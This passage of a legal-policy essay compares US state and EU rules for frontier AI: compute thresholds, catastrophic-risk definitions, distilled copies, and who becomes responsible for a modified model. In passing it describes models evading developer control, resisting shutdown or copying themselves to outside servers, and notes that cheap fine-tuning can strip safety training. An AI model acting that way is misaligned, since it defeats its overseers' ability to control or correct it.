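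If Orrin made the copy, the original RAISE Act would have covered it, because the copy cost more than $5 million and the model Orrin copied had already made it a large developer. Orrin would have needed a safety protocol and safeguards before releasing the copy, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Under the amended act, the copy is not a frontier model, so Orrin can release it without even the short report.

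The two texts lead to nearly the same result if a start-up makes the same copy by sending millions of questions to Orrin's model. Under the original act, the copy would have been a frontier model, but the start-up would have had no duties because it had spent only $6.7 million. A company became a large developer only after spending $100 million in total on training such models. By removing the distillation clause, legislators therefore gave up control over copies that large developers make of their own models and copies made by equally wealthy rivals, but the original act had never covered cheap copies made by outsiders.

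The old clause had other gaps. It covered a smaller model only if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it might not have covered a copy that kept one dangerous skill but lost most of the others. It also excluded a copy of a copy, because the larger model had to be a frontier model of the first kind. To apply the clause, a regulator would have needed to know how two companies had trained their models, and one of them might not have known that its model had been copied.

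The new text still allows one argument for covering Orrin's copy. New York counts the compute used for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning or other material modifications the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". Illinois uses the same words, which Cooley traces to California. Engineers sometimes make a small model by removing parts of a large one and retraining what is left. A lawyer could describe the result as a modified version of the large model and count all 4 × 10^26 operations. That is much harder to argue for a small model that started from random weights and learned only from the large model's answers. Two copies with the same abilities could therefore differ in legal status because of how engineers made them.

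### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Even a large developer with a frontier model has to plan only for what the statute calls "catastrophic risk". California, New York and Illinois define it in nearly identical words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the cost of lost and damaged property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

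- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in share value does not count as damage.

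Most kinds of harm from AI do not meet this test. A biased hiring tool does not meet it, and neither do 30 separate frauds that cost victims $40 million each. Their total of $1.2 billion exceeds the threshold, but no single incident does. SB 53's July draft could have covered a connected series of frauds, because it referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

The change to the cyberattack wording is more important. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the final wording covers an attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a frontier model to write the code for an attack on a hospital network, directing the model at every step, and 60 patients died, the attack would appear to fall outside the final wording. A developer could leave this scenario out of its framework and still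 comply, although many would no doubt include it. The casualty threshold, however, fell from more than 100 in July to more than 50, which widened the coverage.

The definition also makes the distilled copy harder to regulate indirectly. If a terrorist gets help from Orrin's small model, that help does not come from a "frontier model". Orrin therefore arguably has no duty to consider the possibility in its framework, even though the small model learned the skill from the large one.

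Only the third item on the list names loss of control. It requires no crime, so it would cover a model that resisted shutdown while running part of a power grid and caused a blackout in which more than 50 people died. The second item overlaps with it, since an unsupervised model may commit a theft whether or not it has escaped anyone's control. Loss of control is not enough by itself, so a model that copies itself to an outside server poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense if its developer sees no material risk of mass casualties or huge losses. The definitions of reportable incidents mention loss of control separately.

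New York strengthened this part of its law when it weakened others. Under the original act, a "critical harm" had to come through a weapon or through a crime that an AI model committed without supervision. Developers had to describe how they tested whether a model could evade control, but evasion was not a separate route to critical harm. The amended act added that route by copying California's list. New York's opening findings are still less explicit than California's, which name "loss of control" among the dangers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's otherwise similar passage refers only to capabilities "that pose catastrophic risks". Findings create no duties, so the difference would matter only if a court had to interpret an unclear provision.

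Each large developer chooses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and sets them out in its framework, because the statutes do not specify them. A developer that chose a high threshold would still have to publish its approach, so outsiders could criticise it, but a regulator would have no fixed standard to enforce.

### Which companies are covered now

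None of the three laws names a company. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's announcement didn't name any either. But Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to register. The Illinois Senate Democrats gave OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as examples of the models that SB 315 is about.

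Google and xAI very probably belong in the upper tier as well, although developers rarely publish their training compute. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon far exceed the revenue threshold, so their position depends only on the compute used to train their largest general models. It makes no difference to companies of this size whether the threshold is $100 million or $500 million, but it matters to younger laboratories, about which much less is known.

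New York will soon provide the first official list of large frontier developers. They must register by 1 January 2027, and the state must publish the names of those that do. The list will depend on companies' own judgement of whether they qualify, and it will omit developers in the lower tier, which do not have to register. The New York act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without registering but, in a drafting slip, never defines that term. It presumably means a large frontier developer's frontier model. The engrossed Illinois bill also uses the term without defining it.

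The covered class may soon change again. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposal for a second act that would require independent audits, give regulators more authority to examine model development and possibly limit the computing power companies use. Such a limit would make the compute threshold far more important, because a company that crossed it could face restrictions on its computing power as well as paperwork.

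## Whether training compute is a sound legal test

A legal test based on training compute rests on four claims:

- Models trained with more compute tend to have more dangerous capabilities.
- A developer can estimate a model's training compute before releasing it.
- Few companies can cross a high threshold.
- The companies that do cross it can afford the duties.

If all four are true, a compute threshold puts safety duties on the right companies without anyone having to measure danger directly. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) called compute the most suitable metric available at the time for finding the models that deserve scrutiny. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, still defend the test in a later study for the European Commission, but they report that the link between compute and capability has weakened.

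### Estimating the compute

For each token of training text, a network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

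6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in California, New York and Illinois. Using the same method, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of about this size, took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware. If 16,000 processors each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 65 days, they complete about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false declaration.

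The formula covers only the main training run, so it leaves out some of the compute that the laws count. California also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A developer that uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations on the main run and then devotes a fifth of its total compute to reinforcement learning ends up at 1.06 × 10^26, just over the state's threshold. When the main run begins, the developer might not know that it will cross the threshold.

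Developers usually know before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues think a company would be sure one to three weeks before the main run, because it wouldn't commit that much money without a plan. A test of dangerous capabilities can't give an answer that early, because there is no model to test yet.

A company can easily apply the compute test to itself, but outsiders can hardly check the result without the company's records. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it could not confidently place above or below that line. Where developers published too little, it often estimated compute from test scores, a method that missed the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, a range that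 includes the US threshold.

### Whether more compute still means more capability

Good evidence links training compute to a model's general performance. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those with larger training runs were better at predicting the next token. Compute also gives some indication of a model's average score across many tests, but it is a poor guide to performance on any single task. This makes it less suitable for laws concerned with particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

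The link between training compute and capability has weakened partly because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's reasoning with fairly little compute. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on training after the main run. Even including that, R1 took only about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU and the US thresholds. Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed R1 as an example of a modern frontier model when analyzing a bill whose definition of "frontier model" excludes it.

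A developer or user can also get more from a finished model by spending more compute each time it runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a working cyberattack in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Repeated attempts work well for cyberattacks because an attacker can check each one by running it. They work less well where checking is slow or expensive, and they don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding.

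*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed compute thresholds and found none that triggers a duty based on the compute a model uses when it runs. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses much more compute when it runs. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The extra compute costs money on every use, so those who can afford it gain the most.

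Distillation also weakens the link. The copy of Orrin's model took about a twentieth of the US threshold to train and was assumed to keep nearly all of the original's abilities, though real copies usually lose some. Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1% of that used for the main run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This comparison measures time rather than compute, and it doesn't show that Z.ai distilled another company's model. But it suggests that the leading developers aren't the only ones with a dangerous capability for long.

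Better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations at first would need 10^26 after one year and 10^25 after a little over four. A fixed threshold would then fail to cover new models as capable as those it once covered.

Developers have so far mostly put these savings into larger models, so the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models. High training compute is therefore still good evidence that a model is powerful, but low compute is now weak evidence that it is not.

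### How many models cross each threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models developers will have released above each threshold. The table gives their middle estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
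| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives a similar figure of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. It projects more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable, publicly known models, so the true numbers are probably higher.

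Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years. Its middle estimate for 2023 was four models above 10^25, which matched the actual count. Every count they checked from 2020 to 2023 fell within their ranges, but this is weak support because they had built the method on data from the same years. The end of 2024 was a better test, although they had supplied the size of that year's largest model. The method gave 23 models, and Epoch AI had counted 24. Epoch AI's later count of 33 by mid-2025 is also consistent with the forecast for the end of that year.

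The number of companies over the threshold grows more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can release several large models. Schwab and colleagues found that, on outside estimates, neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model above the US threshold of 10^26 operations by July 2026. It is still reasonable to claim that few companies cross that threshold.

The argument that any developer above the threshold can afford the safety duties is much weaker for the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. At the prices assumed for Halden, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. Real costs seem to be similar. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $50 million at those prices, and Anthropic's chief executive has said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A company that can spend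 $14 million on a training run can afford to notify the Commission, but it may find it harder to pay for thorough adversarial testing and strong protection against theft.

### The governor's objection to SB 1047

In his 2024 veto message, Gavin Newsom objected that the bill's test covered both too little and too much. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law about only the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the test applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting.

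The committee's analysis of SB 53 gives a good example of the first problem. In 2022 researchers took an AI system for designing drugs and changed it to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had produced designs for 40,000 potential chemical weapons, though someone would still have had to make the chemicals. Lowering the compute threshold would not bring such a system under California's law, which covers only models designed for general output.

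A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that further narrows the upper tier. His first complaint applies at least as strongly to SB 53. His second has less force, because publishing a safety framework is a lighter burden than following SB 1047's rules on training and release.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues that it should not directly determine high-stakes decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. On this view, compute should only identify the models that need a closer look, and tests of what those models can do should determine what happens next.

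Using the threshold as a filter for closer review is a good answer to the complaint that it covers too much. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the review will show that it is harmless, and the developer loses some time and money. But this does not answer the complaint that the threshold covers too little, because nobody reviews a model that falls below it.

The EU partly solves this problem by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. But the Commission would first have to learn about such a model, and if the model's weights are open, it might by then be too late to prevent copying.

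California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent power, so the compute figure in their laws conclusively determines which models count. Because their duties are lighter than the EU's, wrongly including a model does less harm, but it is harder to add one that was wrongly left out.

### Changing the threshold

Everyone in this debate seems to agree that the compute threshold needs regular revision, but they disagree on whether to raise or lower it. As training becomes more efficient, models can reach the same abilities with less compute, so the threshold would have to fall for the law to keep covering those abilities. One reason to raise it is that regulators have limited staff and can examine only so many models. Another is that society may learn to defend itself against abilities that were once alarming.

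Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since the current one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But the forecasts suggest that 24 to 30 models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2026, so the new threshold would cover more than they intended.

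One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their middle forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would give a regulator a steady workload. But a company would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. A model could also fall outside the rule because a rival had trained something bigger, even if it was as dangerous as models the rule had covered a year earlier.

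The EU and California have chosen different procedures:

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the threshold | The Commission | The Department of Technology |
| How often | When necessary | Every year |
| What the reviewer can do | Change the figure and add other measures, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Recommend changes to the legislature |
| Result by early December 2026 | The threshold is still 10^25 | The first report is due by 1 January 2027 |

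The Commission can act faster, but only California has a fixed date for review. The California Department of Technology has limited room to propose a very different test, however. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. All three criteria favour compute and revenue over tests of capability, although the governor's expert group had advised keeping the option to "change the metrics altogether". Under the statute, the definition should also cover models "at the frontier" of development. That gives the department a reason to raise the compute threshold as models grow, but little reason to propose covering small, dangerous ones.

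The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. But companies have to report incidents only for models above the compute threshold, so the state's reviewers will have the least evidence about the models the threshold may wrongly exclude.

The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. In August, the review's entry in the state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed. The state is also considering stricter rules. In November the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the duties become heavier, a definition that covers too much or too little will do more harm.

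### Regulating companies instead of models

Another option is to place duties on any company that spends enough on developing AI, however much compute each of its models takes. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for example, has no compute threshold and instead uses a company's spending, both over a year and on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

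A test based on the company has some clear advantages. Many safety duties concern how a company behaves, such as how it guards its weights, handles incidents and treats employees who raise concerns. This conduct does not change when its next model takes 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train instead of 9 × 10^25. A company test can also cover distilled copies and models that need heavy compute when used, because it does not depend on how the company achieved the result.

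A threshold of $100 million a year, for example, would cover Halden, which falls outside the upper tier in all three states because its revenue is low. It would also cover Orrin, and the law could then require Orrin to assess its small distilled model as well as the large one.

But the start-up that copied Orrin's model for $6.7 million would still escape a spending test. Such a test therefore does not solve the problem Newsom raised, and it may make that problem worse if legislators use it to replace tests of the model entirely.

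The test could also cover companies that pose no unusual danger. A carmaker might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on software that can only drive. A test that counted all spending on AI compute would cover even more companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which means many other organisations have large computing bills. Legislators could count only spending on general-purpose models, but they would then have to define such models, which is part of what the company test was meant to avoid.

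They would face the same problem when deciding what a covered company must do. A company that had to assess every model it made would spend time on spam filters, but if it had to assess only the dangerous ones, the law would need a way to identify them. SB 53's July 2025 draft combined the two approaches by covering all of a company's foundation models once the company had one very large model. A spending threshold could replace the large model as the trigger, but to reach the start-up's copy, a regulator would still need the power to designate a particular model, as the Commission can.

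## When changing a model makes someone responsible for it

Companies often alter the AI they buy or download, for example by retraining a hiring tool on their own records or teaching a model a new skill. Under the AI Act, the rule for altered high-risk systems depends on what the change does. A rule the Commission added for altered general-purpose models depends mostly on how much computing the change took. The United States has less law on this.

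### Three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system

The current text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 25*, applies to any importer, distributor, deployer or other third party. Such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, which remains high-risk
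- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The Spanish supermarket chain could meet the first condition by putting its own logo on Dunmore's hiring tool, without changing the software. This condition applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the duties differently, which seems to let the two companies agree that Dunmore keeps the duties. The other two conditions don't include those words, so a chain that retrains the tool probably cannot transfer its new duties by contract.

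Dunmore then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", but remains the provider of the copies it sells to everyone else. It must also help the new provider. Tarn could avoid the duty to help by ruling out high-risk uses of its office assistant, but that exception is little use to Dunmore, because its tool is high-risk from the start.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that even a company in Tarn's position may still have duties, because the Act's rule on written agreements with component suppliers has no matching exception. The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the provider may not know that anyone needs its help.

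### What makes a modification substantial

A substantial modification is a change made after a system goes on sale that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if it only "continues to be used by the current deployer". The supermarket chain therefore cannot avoid a new assessment by using its altered tool only in-house.

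The Act's explanatory text is slightly broader than its definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, while the definition requires that the change actually affect compliance. If the chain moves the tool to a new operating system and tests show no difference, the chain has the better argument that the change doesn't count, because a recital cannot override an article.

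The idea comes from EU product safety law. According to Schnurr's summary of the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to that law, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The company making the change need not retest parts the change did not affect. The AI Act's definition does not mention higher risk, so a change that made Dunmore's rankings fairer could count because it affects compliance. Schnurr warns that such a wide reading would discourage companies from improving their systems.

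One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be substantial if the provider had not assessed them in advance. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

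| Change | Reason to call it substantial | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The provider assessed it only for entry-level jobs | The use is still recruitment |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind as before |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different applicants reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied the controls for doing this |
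| The vendor replaces the language model inside | Accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for upgrades |

Schnurr leaves these cases open and wants the Commission to settle them. The first should probably count, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states. The third usually should not, because a vendor that builds a control ought to assess the settings it allows. In the fourth, the vendor remains the provider either way, so the only question is whether it must repeat the assessment.

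Whether a customer becomes a provider depends heavily on what the original provider wrote down. If Dunmore's conformity assessment covers every kind of job and yearly retraining, its customers can hire for any job and retrain the tool each year without becoming providers. If it covers only warehouse jobs, a customer that uses the tool to hire a bookkeeper may take on a provider's duties. Dunmore can pass work to its customers by assessing less, although well-advised customers would prefer a tool that does not expose them to those duties.

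The same approach applies to systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider "pre-determined" and assessed at the start are not substantial modifications. This exemption no longer applies if the system drifts beyond the limits in that assessment, however gradually. Schnurr suggests that regulators might periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would increase companies' costs.

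A system's risks can change even when nobody has substantially modified it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. If the first system has rated a patient low-risk, the second allows larger changes in vital signs before raising the alarm. The first system's vendor then recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives ratings on a scale that its own vendor never tested, and it may miss patients it would previously have detected. The recalibration is not a substantial modification by itself, and nobody has modified the alarm system.

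Changes of purpose can be just as gradual. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot clearly changes the chatbot's purpose. The case is less clear when a company licenses the chatbot for all its staff and the recruiters begin using it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, without any manager having decided to use it for hiring. Schnurr fears that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification.

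### Whether a changed system is still the same system

The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which raises the old philosophical question of when a thing that changes remains the same thing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes a test with three parts. A system remains the same over time if it keeps:

- its function, such as sorting emergency patients by priority
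- its "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements it has to meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
- its "trustworthiness level", a combined measure of how well it meets them.

Ferrario applies this to a hospital system that sorts patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the vendor retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new type of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the vendor does not supervise. Accuracy stays stable, so the vendor insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's test, the change in the set of requirements makes it a different system, unless the vendor had provided for the changes in advance.

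The test explains well why stable accuracy does not settle whether a changed model is a new system. But its third part is too strict for a legal rule if read literally, because any measurable improvement would produce a new system. A regulator would have to decide how far apart two levels can be and still count as equal, which is much the same problem as deciding which modifications are substantial.

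Responsibility is also unclear in this example, because the vendor and the hospital both changed the system and perhaps only the combination was substantial. Article 25 makes the hospital the provider if its own change was substantial, but it has no rule for changes by two organisations that are substantial only when combined.

The vendor has also licensed the system to twelve institutions. If one hospital becomes the provider of its altered copy, the vendor remains responsible for the other eleven. If an inspector then finds a fault in the altered copy, someone has to decide whether the finding applies to the other eleven copies. Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test for whether two stand-alone systems in use at the same time are the same. The hospital's records of what it changed would probably help the inspector more than any general definition of sameness.

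### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Article 25 covers systems, but the Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes its provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission proposed that a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

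The Commission chose a fraction because the same lesson costs more to teach a large model than a small one. If P is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the original training and D′ the number in the modification, the usual formula gives:

6 × P × D′ > ⅓ × 6 × P × D, which simplifies to D′ > D/3

A company that retrains all the parameters of a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens would need to use more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold for responsibility. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer, so almost nobody exceeds it today. The Commission concedes this and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

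A modifier that becomes responsible for a model has fairly light duties if the original was not in the systemic-risk tier. It must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need cover only the data it added. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on that tier's safety duties.

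Many companies fine-tune a model through its maker's online service and never hold the weights, so it is not always obvious who the modifier is. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. Dunmore might therefore not be the modifier even if it supplied all the training examples.

### The same change with and without the original figure

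Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^24 operations modifying a systemic-risk model that took 3 × 10^25 to train:

(5 × 10^24) ÷ (3 × 10^25) = 1/6, or about 17%

That is well below a third of the original model's compute, so the criterion does not make the company a provider. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, but this does not change the result here, because even if the original model took only 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a third of that would be 7 × 10^24, which is still more than the company used.

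Now suppose the original developer has kept its training compute secret. The fallback in the guidelines applies only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The same change exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, so the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

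| What the modifier knows | Threshold | Result of a change of 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 3 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 | Not a provider |
| It has no figure but can estimate about 3 × 10^25 | About 10^25 | Not a provider |
| It has no figure and cannot estimate one | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Provider of a systemic-risk model |

A company can thus bear the full safety duties because another company kept information secret. The fallback threshold is deliberately cautious, since the true threshold is at least as high for any model that entered the tier by crossing 10^25 operations. A modifier near the threshold has good reason to make an estimate and record it.

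Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission does not specify whether to add successive changes together when applying the rule. Three changes of 4 × 10^24 operations to the model in the example would each use about 13% of the original compute, but 40% together. The law firm advises companies to keep a running total.

Orrick infers that the original provider is responsible for a modified model when the change is too small to make the modifier responsible, although the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider anything. The firm suggests contracts with reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines. Such terms are harder to impose for open models, because a developer that restricts modification too much loses the Act's open-source exemption.

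The firm sees one exception, based on the Blue Guide: a modifier that releases the model under its own name becomes the provider, however little it changed. This reading fits the Act's general definition of a provider and the rebranding rule for high-risk systems, but it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, in which the Commission writes that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. A cautious company would assume that it takes on the provider's duties when it renames a model.

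It is also unclear who should notify the Commission when a modification pushes a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model that took 9 × 10^24. The Commission tells providers to count the compute behind any existing weights they build on, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the modified model should cross the threshold. But the change used only 22% of the original compute, so the company is not a provider under the one-third criterion, and the original developer's own model never crossed the threshold.

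### Cheap changes that make a model dangerous

The main objection to the rule is that a harmful change can require very little training. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a short round of fine-tuning can make a model answer dangerous requests it was trained to refuse. Training on specialised material can also add a skill that the original developer left out.

For a model with 400 billion parameters, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes:

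6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 operations

At the prices assumed for Halden, that costs about $33. If the original model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, the one-third threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 500,000 times higher.

The European Commission defends the high threshold by saying it wants "the vast majority" of developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. A bank that trains an existing model on the names of its products, for example, should not have to notify the Commission. The argument matters most for small firms, which could not easily run the evaluations that a systemic-risk model requires.

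Lowering the compute threshold enough to include the $33 change would also include nearly every harmless change, which is a good reason not to lower it. But compute need not be the only test. The guidelines allow for others, because the underlying question is whether a change significantly affects the model's capabilities or systemic risk, and removing safety training could plainly do that. The Commission's question-and-answer page obscures this by stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on the page would conclude that removing every safeguard brings it no duties as a model provider.

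The Commission could instead list changes that make whoever carries them out responsible for the model, regardless of how much computing power they use. Examples include deliberately removing safeguards from a systemic-risk model or training it on material about weapons. This would make the rule clear to companies that intend to comply, but it would do little about an anonymous person who posts an altered model online and has no intention of notifying anyone.

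The original developer is better placed to deal with someone who strips the safety training from published weights. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. But a developer can foresee that strangers will try to remove the safety training, so by the same reasoning it should test for this before releasing the weights. This would cover only models in the systemic-risk tier, since other developers have no safety duties under these rules. Developers also cannot anticipate every dangerous dataset that someone might train the model on.

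### Outside fine-tuners in the United States

In California and New York, the operations a developer uses to change "a preceding foundation model" count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. This clearly covers a company that keeps training its own model. The rule is less clear when the earlier model belongs to someone else.

Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a two-person start-up spends $33 fine-tuning it. If the original compute counts towards the start-up's total, the start-up has made a frontier model and must publish a report when it releases the result. If only the start-up's own compute counts, the start-up has no duties. California's definition of a frontier developer supports the second reading, because it describes someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The first reading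 would also make thousands of hobbyists frontier developers.

The second reading leaves nobody with a clear duty to assess the altered version. The laboratory must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its model, but here an unaffiliated start-up changed the model and released the result. The EU's one-third rule would not make the start-up a provider either, but the Commission could still rely on the broader test of significant change. The two states have no equivalent test.

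Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions is closer to Article 25 because it applies according to what a tool is for. It releases an earlier developer when an unaffiliated person changes the tool's intended use. If Dunmore sold its hiring tool in Denver and an independent consultancy turned it into a product for ranking tenants, the consultancy, not Dunmore, would be the developer of the tenant tool. The word "unaffiliated" prevents Dunmore from escaping its duties by having a subsidiary make the change. Article 25 refers only to a "third-party", which leaves more room for argument about whether a company in the same group counts.

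Colorado's release is also narrower because it does not cover retraining that leaves the tool's intended use unchanged. If the consultancy retrained the tool on one employer's past hires but still sold it for hiring, this rule would not release Dunmore. In the EU, the retraining might be a substantial modification and make the consultancy the sole provider. In Colorado, Dunmore would apparently remain a developer, even though it had not created the tool's new biases. The act would protect Dunmore later, in a discrimination case, by dividing liability according to fault.

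## Models in testing and models used only inside a company

Most safety duties begin when a company does something outsiders can see, such as selling a product or releasing a model. Suppose Orrin, the hypothetical company with billions in revenue, trains a new general-purpose model using 8 × 10^26 operations and has no plan to release it. Its engineers use the model to write software, run experiments and help design its successor, but nobody outside Orrin has access to it. Orrin's duties then depend on which event triggers each law.

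| Law | Event that starts the main duties | Orrin's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for systems | Placing on the market, or putting into service, including for own use | A system built on it is probably covered, but with few duties |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Placing on the market | Disputed |
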